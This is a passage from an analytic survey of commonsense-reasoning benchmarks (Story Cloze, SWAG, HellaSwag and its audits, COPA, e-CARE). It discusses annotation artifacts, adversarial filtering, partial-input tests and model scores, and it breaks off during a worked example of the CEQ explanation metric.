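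A later study suggests that even this figure was too optimistic. *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019) repeated the ending-only test with a system based on BERT, which was trained on far more text than the earlier classifiers. The system scored 80.6% on the original version and 69.1% on version 1.5.

| System | Uses the story? | Version 1.0 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
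| Best baseline of Mostafazadeh and colleagues, 2016 | Yes | 58.5% | |
| Style classifier of Schwartz and colleagues, 2017 | No | 72.4% | |
| The same with a language model, 2017 | Yes | 75.2% | |
| Classifier of Sharma and colleagues, 2018 | No | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| cogcomp, the leading system in early 2018 | Yes | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| BERT-based system, 2019 | No | 80.6% | 69.1% |
| The same BERT-based system, 2019 | Yes | 90.1% | 81.9% |
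| People | Yes | 100% | 100% |

The accuracy of a classifier that sees only the endings is thus a lower limit on how accurately the right ending can be chosen without reading the story. A stronger classifier can find regularities that a weaker one missed, so a dataset that passes this test may fail it when better classifiers appear.

The drop in cogcomp's score from 77.6% to 60.8% is harder to interpret. Cogcomp compared the story and the ending by sequence of events, sentiment and topic. Sharma and colleagues conclude that it had relied on artifacts in the old endings. They may be right, but the new wrong endings are edited versions of the right ones, so they match the story's topic more closely than the old wrong endings did. Some of the drop could come from items where cogcomp's legitimate clues no longer help.

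Including the story raised the BERT-based system's accuracy by 9.5 points on version 1.0 and 12.8 on version 1.5. Most of the useful information was in the fourth sentence. Removing it sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the second or third sentence slightly improved accuracy on version 1.5. For many items, the task was therefore closer to judging whether one sentence follows another than to keeping track of a story.

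Sharma and colleagues recommended that researchers report scores on both versions. That August, rspeer (2018) pointed out in a post on the competition's forum, *Where is Story Cloze Test 1.5?*, that the new version was not at the address given in the paper.

*GSLM2* (2026), a study of models that process speech directly, uses a spoken version of the test in which each distractor is the right ending of another story. This avoids the style problem entirely, because nobody had to write a wrong ending. But the distractor is usually about something else, so the test again measures topical fit, as MCNC largely did. HellaSwag instead uses distractors written by a machine.

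### Scores near the ceiling

Accuracy on the original kind of item kept rising. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reports 97.9% for T-Few, a method that trains a small number of added parameters on a few examples. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has the highest score, 99.6%, according to figures in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025). That score is for the English items in XStoryCloze, a version of the test in English and ten other languages. The older GPT-3.5-turbo scored 96.8% on the same items.

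A model that scores 99.6% misses about one item in 250, so the test can no longer separate strong models. Many benchmarks have reached this point. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that at least one model family had passed 80% on 27 of the 52 benchmarks it examined. It also notes that lower scores on a newer benchmark could be due to harder items or less contamination.

If the English items of XStoryCloze are similar to those of version 1.0, the known artifacts in the endings do not fully explain GPT-4's near-perfect score. The best ending-only system in the table misses about one item in five on version 1.0, and GPT-4 must have answered almost all items like the ones it misses correctly. Contamination might explain this, since the original items date from 2016. An ending-only classifier as strong as GPT-4 might also find regularities that BERT missed. Still, the simplest explanation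 for most of these items is that GPT-4 used the story, even if it needed little more than the fourth sentence.

Low scores are now more informative than high ones because researchers can investigate what caused them. GPT-4 scored 77.6% on the Burmese items, but 93.2% when the items were first translated into English, so most of its errors came from difficulty with Burmese rather than with the events in the stories.

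Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, report some of the newest scores, using likelihood scoring. Gemma-2-2B scored 82.7% in English and 63.7% in Hindi, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 85.0% and 68.0%. Both are small models from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. To find out which internal components the models used, the researchers looked for features, or patterns of internal activity, that grew stronger as a text became more like a story, and then switched them off.

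This lowered Gemma's English accuracy by 9.1 points more than switching off the same number of random features did, and Llama's by 6.4 points more. Neither model's accuracy fell by a comparable amount on a set of elementary science questions. Features that respond to stories therefore seem to contribute to the choice of ending. They don't necessarily reflect an understanding of the plot, since the automatic descriptions of many of them mention punctuation and sentence endings.

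Tasks without two ready-made endings remain difficult. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) used a modern form of the narrative cloze in which models had to work out a hidden event in each of 156 storylines, and few exceeded 50%. *QUIET* (2026) has models fill several connected gaps in a story and grades the results from 0 to 1 by how well they meet a set of constraints. Of the 12 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average (0.76) and GPT-3.5-turbo the lowest (0.54). These grades partly reflect creative writing and are not accuracies, but they separate models that would all score close to 100% on Story Cloze.

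Choosing the better of two endings is also easier than noticing that a story is incoherent. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) tested models on pairs of coherent and incoherent stories. A classifier could reliably tell the two apart from the models' internal activity, but the models' own ratings did not separate them well. Models that reason before answering had the same trouble. The models were better at catching an event that clashed with its setting, such as a rainy day in the desert, than one that clashed with an earlier fact about a character, such as a vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger. General knowledge of deserts is enough to make the rain seem odd, but noticing the problem with the cheeseburger requires remembering that the character is a vegetarian.

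## HellaSwag: endings written by a machine to fool a machine

In HellaSwag, a model reads the start of a video description or a how-to article and chooses among four continuations. One is the real continuation, and a language model wrote the other three. This avoids the habits of human writers that made so many wrong endings in the Story Cloze Test easy to spot. But machine-written text has its own patterns, so the researchers trained a second model to recognise the fake endings and replaced the ones it identified. They had already used this method in an earlier test, SWAG, which BERT came close to solving in the year the test appeared.

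### How SWAG chose its wrong endings

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) has 113,000 four-option items, made from pairs of consecutive captions from YouTube clips and films. The model gets the first caption and the subject of the second, and has to choose how the second caption continues. In one item, a woman on a stage takes a seat at the piano. The correct ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and one of the wrong endings has her sitting on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

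A small recurrent language model wrote 1,023 candidate endings for each context. Adversarial filtering then cut these to nine, as follows:

1. Take nine candidates for each context as its current distractors.
2. Split the contexts at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. On the training part, train a classifier (the discriminator) to score real endings above the current distractors.
4. In the test part, find the easy distractors, meaning those for which score(real ending) > score(distractor).
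5. Replace up to two easy distractors per context with unused candidates that the discriminator scores higher.
6. Go back to step 2 with a new split, and stop when the discriminator's accuracy no longer falls.

Each round uses a new split, so the discriminator is always tested on contexts it did not train on. The aim is a dataset from which a classifier of the same type cannot learn anything useful, however someone later splits it.

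SWAG's discriminator combined four simple models that used only stylistic features, including an ending's length, the probability of its words and the arrangement of its common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then compared each real ending with five of the surviving fakes, and the researchers removed gibberish and any fake that a worker liked best. On the finished test, the majority vote of five people was right 88% of the time. The best model, which used an early pretrained network called ELMo, scored 59.2%. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained because their filter checked only style.

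### Why BERT solved it

BERT scored 86.7% after fine-tuning. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) retrained and retested it on damaged versions of the items to find out how it did this. Without the context, it still scored 74.8%. Keeping the context but scrambling the words of each ending lowered its score by less than ten points. With no context and scrambled endings, it scored 60.4%, more than the ELMo system had scored on intact items.

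The researchers traced the problem to the model that wrote the endings. They ran the filter again on endings like SWAG's, with the larger version of BERT as the discriminator, and BERT's accuracy never dropped below about 75%. A filter can only choose among the candidates it is given, and almost none of these could pass for human writing. When GPT, the first model in OpenAI's series, wrote the candidates instead, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

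### A better writer, a stronger filter and longer endings

HellaSwag therefore uses GPT to write the endings and BERT to filter them. It keeps the YouTube captions, which come from ActivityNet, drops the film captions, and adds passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles.

BERT's accuracy on WikiHow rose with the length of the endings, levelling off at about 35% for one sentence, 40% for two and 50% for three. A longer ending gives GPT more chances to make a mistake that BERT can detect, but people also notice more mistakes. HellaSwag uses two-sentence endings after up to three sentences of context, a combination described as a "Goldilocks" zone. The captions are much shorter, and at first people chose a fake ending 40% of the time.

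| | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a fake ending | 13 tokens | 41 tokens |
| People, before human filtering | 60% | 93.5% |
| BERT, before human filtering | 25.5% | 41.1% |
| Items kept | 25,000 | 45,000 |
| People, finished test | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| BERT, finished test | 51.7% | 45.0% |

Over several rounds, workers rated the endings and the researchers replaced fakes that seemed realistic. The researchers then kept the contexts on which workers agreed most. As with Story Cloze, the human score of 95.6% therefore partly reflects which items were kept.

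BERT scored 47.3% overall, GPT 41.7% and the ELMo system 33.3%. Half of the test items concern activities or subjects absent from the training items, and BERT scored about five points lower on those. For a WikiHow passage about blaming technology for unfinished homework, BERT wrongly chose an incoherent ending about flying at high speed on a plane, apparently because of the technology-related words.

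Zellers and colleagues concluded that models like BERT learn surface patterns in a particular dataset and lack robust common sense. The low score alone is weak evidence for this, because GPT wrote the distractors and only those that BERT could not reject stayed in the test, so both models were bound to do badly. The ELMo system's fall from 59% to 33% is stronger evidence, because that system played no part in making HellaSwag. BERT's results on the damaged SWAG items also support the conclusion, since it hardly needed the context. When the researchers filtered with the smaller BERT and tested the larger one, it scored 63%. A model stronger than the filter therefore gains something, but this one still fell far short of human accuracy.

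About two thirds of HellaSwag's items come from WikiHow, and it is unclear what they test. In the homework example, the gold answer is that most people, including the teacher, have had trouble with technology. That sentence continues a piece of advice rather than describing what happens next, and the ability to continue advice may have little to do with predicting events.

### The 2025 audit

HellaSwag became one of the most widely used tests of common sense. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, examined all 10,042 items of its validation set, which most evaluators use because the makers kept the test answers private. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, label each item in two rounds, first for bad grammar and nonsense, then for whether the gold answer was the best option and whether any others were just as good. They gave Claude the gold answer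 in both rounds.

| Problem | All items | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical context | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| Ungrammatical distractor | 39.4% | 43.5% | 37.5% |
| Nonsensical distractor | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| Another option as good as the gold answer | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| No sensible option | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Gold answer not the best | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

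In the first round, Claude judged only 4.9% of items free of problems. These are one model's judgements, and some seem harsh. The contexts from video captions stop mid-sentence by design. Claude was instructed to ignore this, but a rate of 95.7% suggests that it may not always have done so. People wrote the captions, some of them clumsily (in one, a man "takes an knife"). GPT wrote only the wrong endings, so it isn't the source of the ungrammatical contexts, although Chizhov and colleagues blame it for them.

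The figure for nonsensical distractors also overstates the problem, because HellaSwag was designed to have wrong endings that people would find ridiculous. But many are ridiculous on their own, so a model can reject them without reading the context. The 21.1% of items with several good answers are a clearer fault, because a model can lose the point for choosing a sensible ending. When Chizhov and colleagues accepted every option that Claude considered equally good, every model they tested scored higher.

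They then ran a partial-input test on ten models, removing everything except the opening words of the unfinished sentence. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and scoring | With context | Without context | Same choice both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, likelihood | 46% | 37% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, likelihood | 62% | 47% | 69% |
| OLMo 2 32B, likelihood | 87% | 65% | 74% |
| OLMo 2 32B, options listed | 86% | 50% | 50% |
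| Qwen 2.5 32B, likelihood | 84% | 62% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, options listed | 92% | 70% | 70% |

On average, the models made the same choice with and without the context on 68% of items. Chizhov and colleagues infer that the context plays no decisive role in those items and that HellaSwag cannot accurately measure common sense. The first inference goes somewhat too far, because a model that picks the right ending both times may still have used the context when it had it. For the 32-billion-parameter models, the context raised scores by 22 to 36 points. But scores of 50% to 70% from the endings alone, where guessing gives 25%, show that the filter no longer works. It removed the artifacts that BERT could detect in 2019, and later models detect others.

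Contamination could also raise these scores. Chizhov and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, since the models often repeated their wrong answers too. That argument is good for the small models, which gave the same wrong answer on 23% to 41% of items, but weaker for the large ones, which did so on 3% to 12%. WikiHow is a public website, and a model trained on its articles could assign higher probability to the real endings even if its training data included no HellaSwag items.

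Models can also guess some answers from their length. Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the gold answer was the longest option and 59% when a distractor was.

Chizhov and colleagues propose GoldenSwag, a filtered subset that keeps 1,525 of the 10,042 items. They removed the most items for bad contexts (4,064) and ungrammatical distractors (1,975). They also removed items with several good answers or very uneven lengths, and finally 1,076 that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the context. Large models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on the full set, and small ones scored lower. The small models did worse than chance when they saw only the endings.

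That last result is largely due to the final filtering step, which removed the items that these same models could answer from the endings alone. This step is another form of adversarial filtering, with deletion instead of replacement, and it has the same weakness. GoldenSwag also barely tests video events any more, because 98.2% of its items come from WikiHow.

### Seven ways to ask about the same scene

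Even cleaner items would not show whether a model that answers a question correctly can still do so when the question changes. *HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rewriting each of 1,600 English and Chinese questions in seven ways. Alibaba's Qwen-Max drafted 24,260 variants, and human checkers kept 11,200. In one original item, a lady walks to a barbell, bends down and grabs the pole, and the answer marked correct is that she stands and lifts the weight over her head.

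| Variant | Changed question | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Problem restatement | The same scene in other words | She hoists the barbell above her head |
| Reverse conversion | She lifts the weight. What was the situation before? | She walked to a barbell and grabbed the pole |
| Causal inference | Why did she lift it? | She is exercising |
| Sentence ordering | Which order do these three sentences go in? | 2-1-3 |
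| Scenario refinement | She changes her mind. Instead of lifting the barbell, she … | swings and lands in her arms |
| Negative transformation | The lady will not … | swing and land in her arms |
| Critical testing | She has forgotten her gloves and postpones her workout. The lady … | None of the options is suitable |

Li and colleagues tested 41 models. They report accuracy on originals, accuracy on variants, and a consistency score, which is the share of variants for which a model gets both the variant and its original right.

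| | Originals | Variants | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 76.1% | 69.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 90.6% | 73.7% | 69.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2% | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 51.3% | 37.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 69.1% | 45.0% | 31.7% |

The score pairs each original with one variant at a time, so GPT-4o's 69.3% does not mean it got an original and all seven of its variants right. Guessing would get about 6% of pairs right, but Li and colleagues report 0.0015%, which is the chance of guessing all eight questions correctly. The human figure doesn't quite fit the formula either. People missed 4.0% of originals and 3.1% of variants, so they could have failed at most 7.1% of the pairs, but the table implies 9.0%.

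Because people found the variants no harder than the originals, Li and colleagues argue that the models do not truly understand the knowledge behind the questions. But the drop in the models' scores was very uneven across the variants. For almost all the models, more than half of it came from negative transformation and scenario refinement. Restating the problem, asking for the cause and putting sentences in order lowered scores only a little. Restatement ought to have lowered them a lot if the models had merely memorised HellaSwag's phrasing.

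On negative transformation, average accuracy was 9%, far below the 25% or so expected from a model that lacked the knowledge and guessed. The most likely explanation is that the models ignored the word "not" and picked the expected action. This error is understandable, at least when the evaluator scores options by likelihood, as Li and colleagues did for the open models, because the correct option may be a true statement that people rarely write. For example, people write that someone will not lift a barbell, but they rarely write that a lady will not swing and land in her arms, even when that is true.

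Scenario refinement tests whether a model adjusts its expectations after one fact changes, which should make it the most interesting variant. But its gold answer is one of the original distractors, with the context altered to make it fit. In the barbell example, that ending still doesn't fit, because a lady who decides against lifting a barbell has no obvious reason to land in her own arms. Failing this item therefore doesn't show that a model lacks common sense. Critical testing has a different flaw for the open models, because likelihood scoring has no sensible way to handle "none of the above".

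The consistency scores also suggest that missing knowledge is not the main cause. If it were, a model that failed an original item would usually fail its variants too. But GPT-4o got both right on 69.3% of pairs, close to the roughly 68% (90% × 76%) expected if the errors were unrelated. The results for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B are similar, though errors overlap more for Qwen-Max and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the English items.

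Prompting also made a large difference. With three worked examples and a chain of thought in English, the open models' average accuracy on the variants rose from 45% to 65%, although their knowledge of the events had not changed. Part of that rise may come from the switch to scoring written answers. HellaSwag-Pro is good evidence that a model's HellaSwag score does not carry over to other questions about the same scene. It is weaker evidence of why, and the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier.

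### Scores in 2026

In 2019, Zellers and colleagues extrapolated that matching human performance on HellaSwag would take a billion hours of training on a graphics processor of the time, unless algorithms improved. The best recent base models, which have not yet had instruction training, are about five points short of human performance. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) and the Chinese company DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) list scores for each company's own models and for rival models.

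| Base model | Worked examples | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 10 | 90.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 10 | 90.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 10 | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 10 | 89.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 10 | 89.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 10 | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 85.7% |

The six models given ten examples scored within about two points of each other. The two closely related versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 differ by three points, probably because the companies tested them differently. With 10,000 items, a two-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but if a fifth of the items have several good answers, the gap may only show which good answer a model picks. The test also no longer shows progress between some generations of models. Nemotron 3 Super scored 88.97% in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and its successor scored 88.96%.

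HellaSwag remains more useful for weaker models. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), ten base models with different designs score between 61.1% and 86.0%. Developers also use tests of this kind, which take little compute, to choose between designs before a full training run, as *Olmo 3* (2025) describes. For instance, *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) uses HellaSwag to compare ways of feeding tokens into a small model. The standard design scored 57.8% and the alternatives between 51.4% and 53.3%. Without length normalisation, the standard design scored 44.2%, so changing the scoring rule made more difference than changing the design.

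Other researchers use HellaSwag to check whether changing a model has side effects. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports a change that stops Google's Gemma 4 models from repeating themselves, and tests the changed models on 500 HellaSwag items. The largest model's score went from 75.6% to 75.8%, with a margin of error of about five points either way. A test this size would reveal serious damage but could easily miss a loss of two or three points.

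## COPA and e-CARE: choosing a cause or an effect

Each item in COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) and e-CARE (explainable causal reasoning) describes one event, the premise, and lists two alternatives. The item specifies whether the model has to choose the more plausible cause or the more plausible effect of the premise. In HellaSwag and the Story Cloze Test, the right ending may be a result of the earlier events or just the next thing to happen, and the items don't specify which.

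### COPA's thousand items

Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Adrian Bejan and Andrew Gordon introduced COPA in 2011. Half of its 1,000 items ask for a cause and half for an effect. The test's web page, Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, gives these examples:

| Premise | Question | Gold answer | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man broke his toe. | Cause? | He dropped a hammer on his foot. | He got a hole in his sock. |
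| I tipped the bottle. | Result? | The liquid in the bottle poured out. | The liquid in the bottle froze. |
| I knocked on my neighbor's door. | Result? | My neighbor invited me in. | My neighbor left his house. |

A distractor can be plausible. A neighbour who hears a knock could leave by the back door, but is more likely to invite the visitor in. *SemEval-2012 Task 7* (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012) describes the items as tests of defeasible inference, since the premise guarantees neither alternative. Two people answered every item and disagreed on 26, which the makers replaced with items that people agreed on. As with Story Cloze, the human score of 99% is partly a result of selecting items this way.

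COPA has 500 items for development, 500 for testing and no training set, so systems had to get their causal knowledge elsewhere. Most early systems got it from word counts. They computed the pointwise mutual information between words in the premise and words in each alternative, and chose the alternative with the stronger association. The kind of text mattered more than the amount. Counts from Project Gutenberg books gave an accuracy of 58.8%. Counts from nearly a million personal stories on blogs, about an eighth as much text, gave 65.2%, and ten times as many stories added only 0.2 points.

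Gordon and colleagues doubted that large text collections could readily supply the necessary information, and suggested that systems might have to reason about each premise as a new situation. But Gao, Ding and colleagues found in *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (2023) that GPT-4, which learned mainly by predicting text, scored 98.1%. Either GPT-4 had seen the items, which had been public for over a decade, or text contains far more causal knowledge than counts of nearby words can extract, or both.

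### Clues in the alternatives

By 2019 researchers were using the 500 development items to fine-tune models. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, checked those items for artifacts. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to solve simple mental tasks but was reacting to its handler's involuntary signals.) For each word in the alternatives they calculated three numbers:

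applicability = number of items with the word in exactly one alternative

productivity = share of those items in which that alternative is the gold answer

coverage = applicability / total number of items

| Word | Applicability | Coverage | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 106 | 21.2% | 57.5% |
| the | 85 | 17.0% | 38.8% |
| to | 82 | 16.4% | 40.2% |
| was | 55 | 11.0% | 61.8% |
| in | 47 | 9.4% | 55.3% |

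A word with a productivity of 50% is useless as a clue. Figures below 50% are as useful as figures above it, because a model can learn to avoid "the" as easily as to prefer "a". Still, no single word helps much. Choosing the alternative with "a" and guessing on all other items would give an accuracy of 51.6%, and getting 61 of the 106 items with that clue right could easily be luck.

The partial-input test is better evidence. RoBERTa scored 59.6% when trained and tested on the alternatives alone, so COPA's alternatives contain artifacts. These are weaker than the artifacts in the Story Cloze endings, where a style classifier reached 72.4%.

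The researchers then divided the test items into an easy set, containing the 190 items that RoBERTa answered correctly without the premise in all three of its training runs, and a hard set containing the other 310. Given the premise, BERT scored 83.9% on the easy items and 71.9% on the hard ones. The best word-count system scored 75.3% and 69.0%, so BERT's advantage came mostly from the easy items.

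To remove the artifacts, the researchers had people write a second premise for each development item that makes the distractor the right answer. In one original item, a stain came out of a shirt. The right answer is "I bleached the shirt" and the distractor is "I patched the shirt". In the mirrored item, the shirt no longer has a hole, so "I patched the shirt" is right. Each alternative is right in one item and wrong in the other, so its wording alone cannot favour either answer. The full set, *Balanced COPA*, has 500 original and 500 mirrored items. On samples of 100, the majority vote of three people was right on 100% of the original items and 97% of the mirrored ones.

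Kavumba and colleagues used the mirrored items only for training and tested models on COPA's original test items. The table also includes a version with half the balanced items, which matches the size of the original training set.

| Model | Training items | All test items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 500 original | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | 500 balanced | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
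| BERT | 1,000 balanced | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | 500 original | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | 500 balanced | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 balanced | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

With the full balanced set, BERT lost two points overall, which is within the variation between its training runs, and RoBERTa gained 1.3. BERT's nine-point loss on the easy items supports the researchers' conclusion that it had relied on the clues but could learn much of the task without them. They also conclude that balancing improves accuracy on the hard items, but the evidence for this is weaker, because RoBERTa's hard score barely changed when the number of training items stayed at 500. Its gain with the full set probably came from having twice as much training data.

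Mirroring removes only the clues that work without the premise. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, shuffled the words of each alternative to look for clues that depend on the premise. In one item, a host cancels a party either because she worried she would catch the flu or because she was certain she had it. The correct answer became "She had was she the certain flu." RoBERTa still averaged 78% on the shuffled items.

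The 2022 study shows that most COPA items can be solved without working out who did what to whom. It calls the remaining clues superficial, but I disagree about many of them, because a person who saw "hammer", "dropped" and "foot" in any order could also work out how the man broke his toe.

In the same study, RoBERTa trained on just eight examples scored 83.0% on the items that most of the models had solved when the words were shuffled, and 55.7% on the rest. The overall score implies that the second group has only about 90 items. The split also depended on RoBERTa's own results, so its near-chance score on that group is weak evidence about other models.

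Models may also be better at one causal direction than the other. *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT and Llama 2 7B chose effects more accurately than causes, and suggests this is because an event usually has more possible causes than effects. But a COPA item lists only two alternatives, so the unlisted causes could affect accuracy only indirectly, for instance by making the model less certain. Both models did use more uncertain language when choosing causes.

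### Building e-CARE from general statements

COPA is small, and it does not test whether a model knows why a cause has its effect. Du, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *e-CARE*, addressed both problems by starting with the explanations and working backwards:

1. They took general statements from GenericsKB, a collection of sentences such as "Trees remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere". They kept the 1% with the highest quality scores and dropped long or complex statements, those with named entities, and those that only put a thing in a category. This left 19,746.
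2. Each statement went to between one and three annotators, who wrote a cause and an effect that it could explain. They could decline if nothing suitable came to mind.
3. A random choice decided whether the item would ask for the cause or the effect. The same annotator then wrote a distractor close to the right answer, without simply adding "not".
4. Adversarial filtering replaced distractors that were easy to reject. In each of 25 rounds, RoBERTa compared them with 20 distractors from other items, and the hardest candidate often took the original's place.

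The finished dataset has 21,324 items and 13,048 different explanations. One item looks like this:

| Part of the item | Text |
|---|---|
| Premise | Tom holds a copper block by hand and heats it on fire. |
| Question | What is the effect? |
| Gold answer | His fingers feel burnt immediately. |
| Distractor | The copper block keeps the same. |
| Explanation | Copper is a good thermal conductor. |

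A second item, about a computer that disperses heat badly, has the same explanation. The gold answer is that designers add copper tubes, and the distractor is that they put the computer in ice water.

The filter can also pair a premise with a distractor written for a different premise. Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, quote two items that they think even people would find difficult. One asks for the effect of a man analysing the composition of soil, and the distractor is "He did it." The other asks why a woman sells rose seeds. The gold answer is that Maria plants a lot of roses, and the distractor is about a woman whose husband expects her to become rich after a great harvest. Borrowed distractors would produce mismatches like these, but Yang and colleagues do not trace where the distractors came from.

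### Scores on e-CARE

Du and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller versions of several models. They also ran a partial-input test on three of them by hiding the premise.

| Model | Without the premise | With the premise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.3% | 69.5% |
| RoBERTa | 56.4% | 70.7% |
| BART | | 71.7% |
| XLNet | | 74.6% |
| ALBERT | | 74.6% |
| BERT | 54.5% | 75.4% |
| People | | 92.0% |

The paper's text names ALBERT as the best model, at 73.86%, but BERT has the highest score in its table. With 4,264 test items, even 54.5% is reliably above chance, so a few artifacts remained after filtering. The human score comes from a sample of 200 items on which people, unlike the models, could also answer "None of the above".

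RoBERTa scored almost five points below BERT on e-CARE, which is odd because Gao and colleagues found the opposite order on COPA. There, versions of the same size scored 80.5% for RoBERTa and 75.4% for BERT. The most likely reason is that the filter tended to select distractors that RoBERTa had difficulty rejecting, much as HellaSwag's filter did with BERT.

Later models score higher without fine-tuning. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 or earlier on both datasets, with and without a chain of thought.

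| Model | COPA | COPA, chain of thought | e-CARE | e-CARE, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 81.2% | 68.4% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.7% | 94.4% | 77.8% | 77.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.8% | 95.1% | 81.4% | 80.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1% | 99.1% | 86.1% | 86.4% |

Claude 3 Opus matches people on COPA and is about six points behind them on e-CARE, where it scores slightly above the 84.5% that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4. Writing out intermediate reasoning made almost no difference, except for Llama 2 on COPA. That makes sense if most items depend on a single fact, because a model that has not learned that copper conducts heat cannot derive it by writing out more steps. Extra reasoning also doesn't help with an item whose options are badly matched.

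Chi and colleagues take the results as evidence that models mostly recall causal knowledge from their training, and they support this with lower scores on questions made from newer articles. The COPA and e-CARE scores alone cannot show whether this is right, because a model could reach the same answer by recalling that copper conducts heat and applying that to Tom's fingers, or by recalling a similar accident.

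### Explaining a cause

In e-CARE's second task, a model receives a cause and its effect and writes an explanation. Du and colleagues had three people judge whether each explanation accounted for the effect. The judges accepted 89.5% of the human-written explanations and 20% of GPT-2's. Training GPT-2 to choose and explain together raised its accuracy on the choices from 69.5% to 71.1%, and its share of valid explanations from 20% to 26.5%. Both versions of GPT-2 were given the correct answer to explain, even when they would have chosen the wrong one, so these figures do not measure how well the model could justify its own choices.

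Gao and colleagues repeated the task with newer models. The table compares human judgements with BLEU, an automatic measure of how many of an explanation's short word sequences also appear in the recorded explanation.

| Writer | Judged valid | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 20.0% | 32.0 |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned | 63.0% | 40.3 |
| FLAN-T5 11B, fine-tuned | 66.0% | 38.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.0% | 7.3 |
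| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 6.5 |
| People | 89.5% | 35.5 |

GPT-4 has the lowest BLEU score in the table but the highest validity of any model. It wrote longer explanations in its own words, while the fine-tuned models had learned the dataset's short style. The gap between GPT-4 and people is too uncertain to mean much, because Gao and colleagues judged 100 explanations from GPT-4, and the human figure comes from the earlier study, which used different judges.

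Matching the recorded explanation is also a poor goal when that explanation is weak. In one item, Mary sends her boyfriend a crying emoticon and he calls to comfort her. The recorded explanation is that emoticons are combinations of characters that represent emotions. This helps explain how he knew she was sad, but not why he called. Yang and colleagues consider the explanation incorrect, but it might meet the standard set by Du and colleagues, who require explanations only to be plausible, not complete.

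### The CEQ score

Du and colleagues also proposed an automatic measure that needs no recorded explanation. The causal explanation quality (CEQ) score is the amount by which an explanation X raises the estimated strength of the link between a cause C and an effect E:

CEQ = cs(C, E given X) − cs(C, E)

cs(C, E given X) = the larger of cs(C + X, E) and cs(C, E + X)

Here cs stands for causal strength, and the plus sign means joining two texts together. The strength of the link between two texts comes from every pair of words with one word from each:

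cs(C, E) = sum of cs(w, v) for all words w in C and v in E / (number of words in C + number of words in E)

cs(w, v) = count(w, v) / (count(w) × count(v)^0.66)

The counts come from a large text collection. A pair of words scores highly if the two occur together often relative to how common each word is.

A small example with invented strengths shows how this works. The cause is "copper heated" and the effect is "fingers burnt".

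| Word | Strength with "fingers" | Strength with "burnt" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| copper | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| heated | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| conducts | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| heat | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Without an explanation, the strength is (0.04 + 0.36) / 4 = 0.10. The next table shows the strength after adding each of four possible explanations to the cause, assuming that adding them to the effect would give a lower value. Each occurrence of a word counts separately.

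| Explanation | New strength | CEQ |
|---|---|---|
| Copper conducts heat | (0.40 + 0.50) / 7 = 0.129 | 0.029 |
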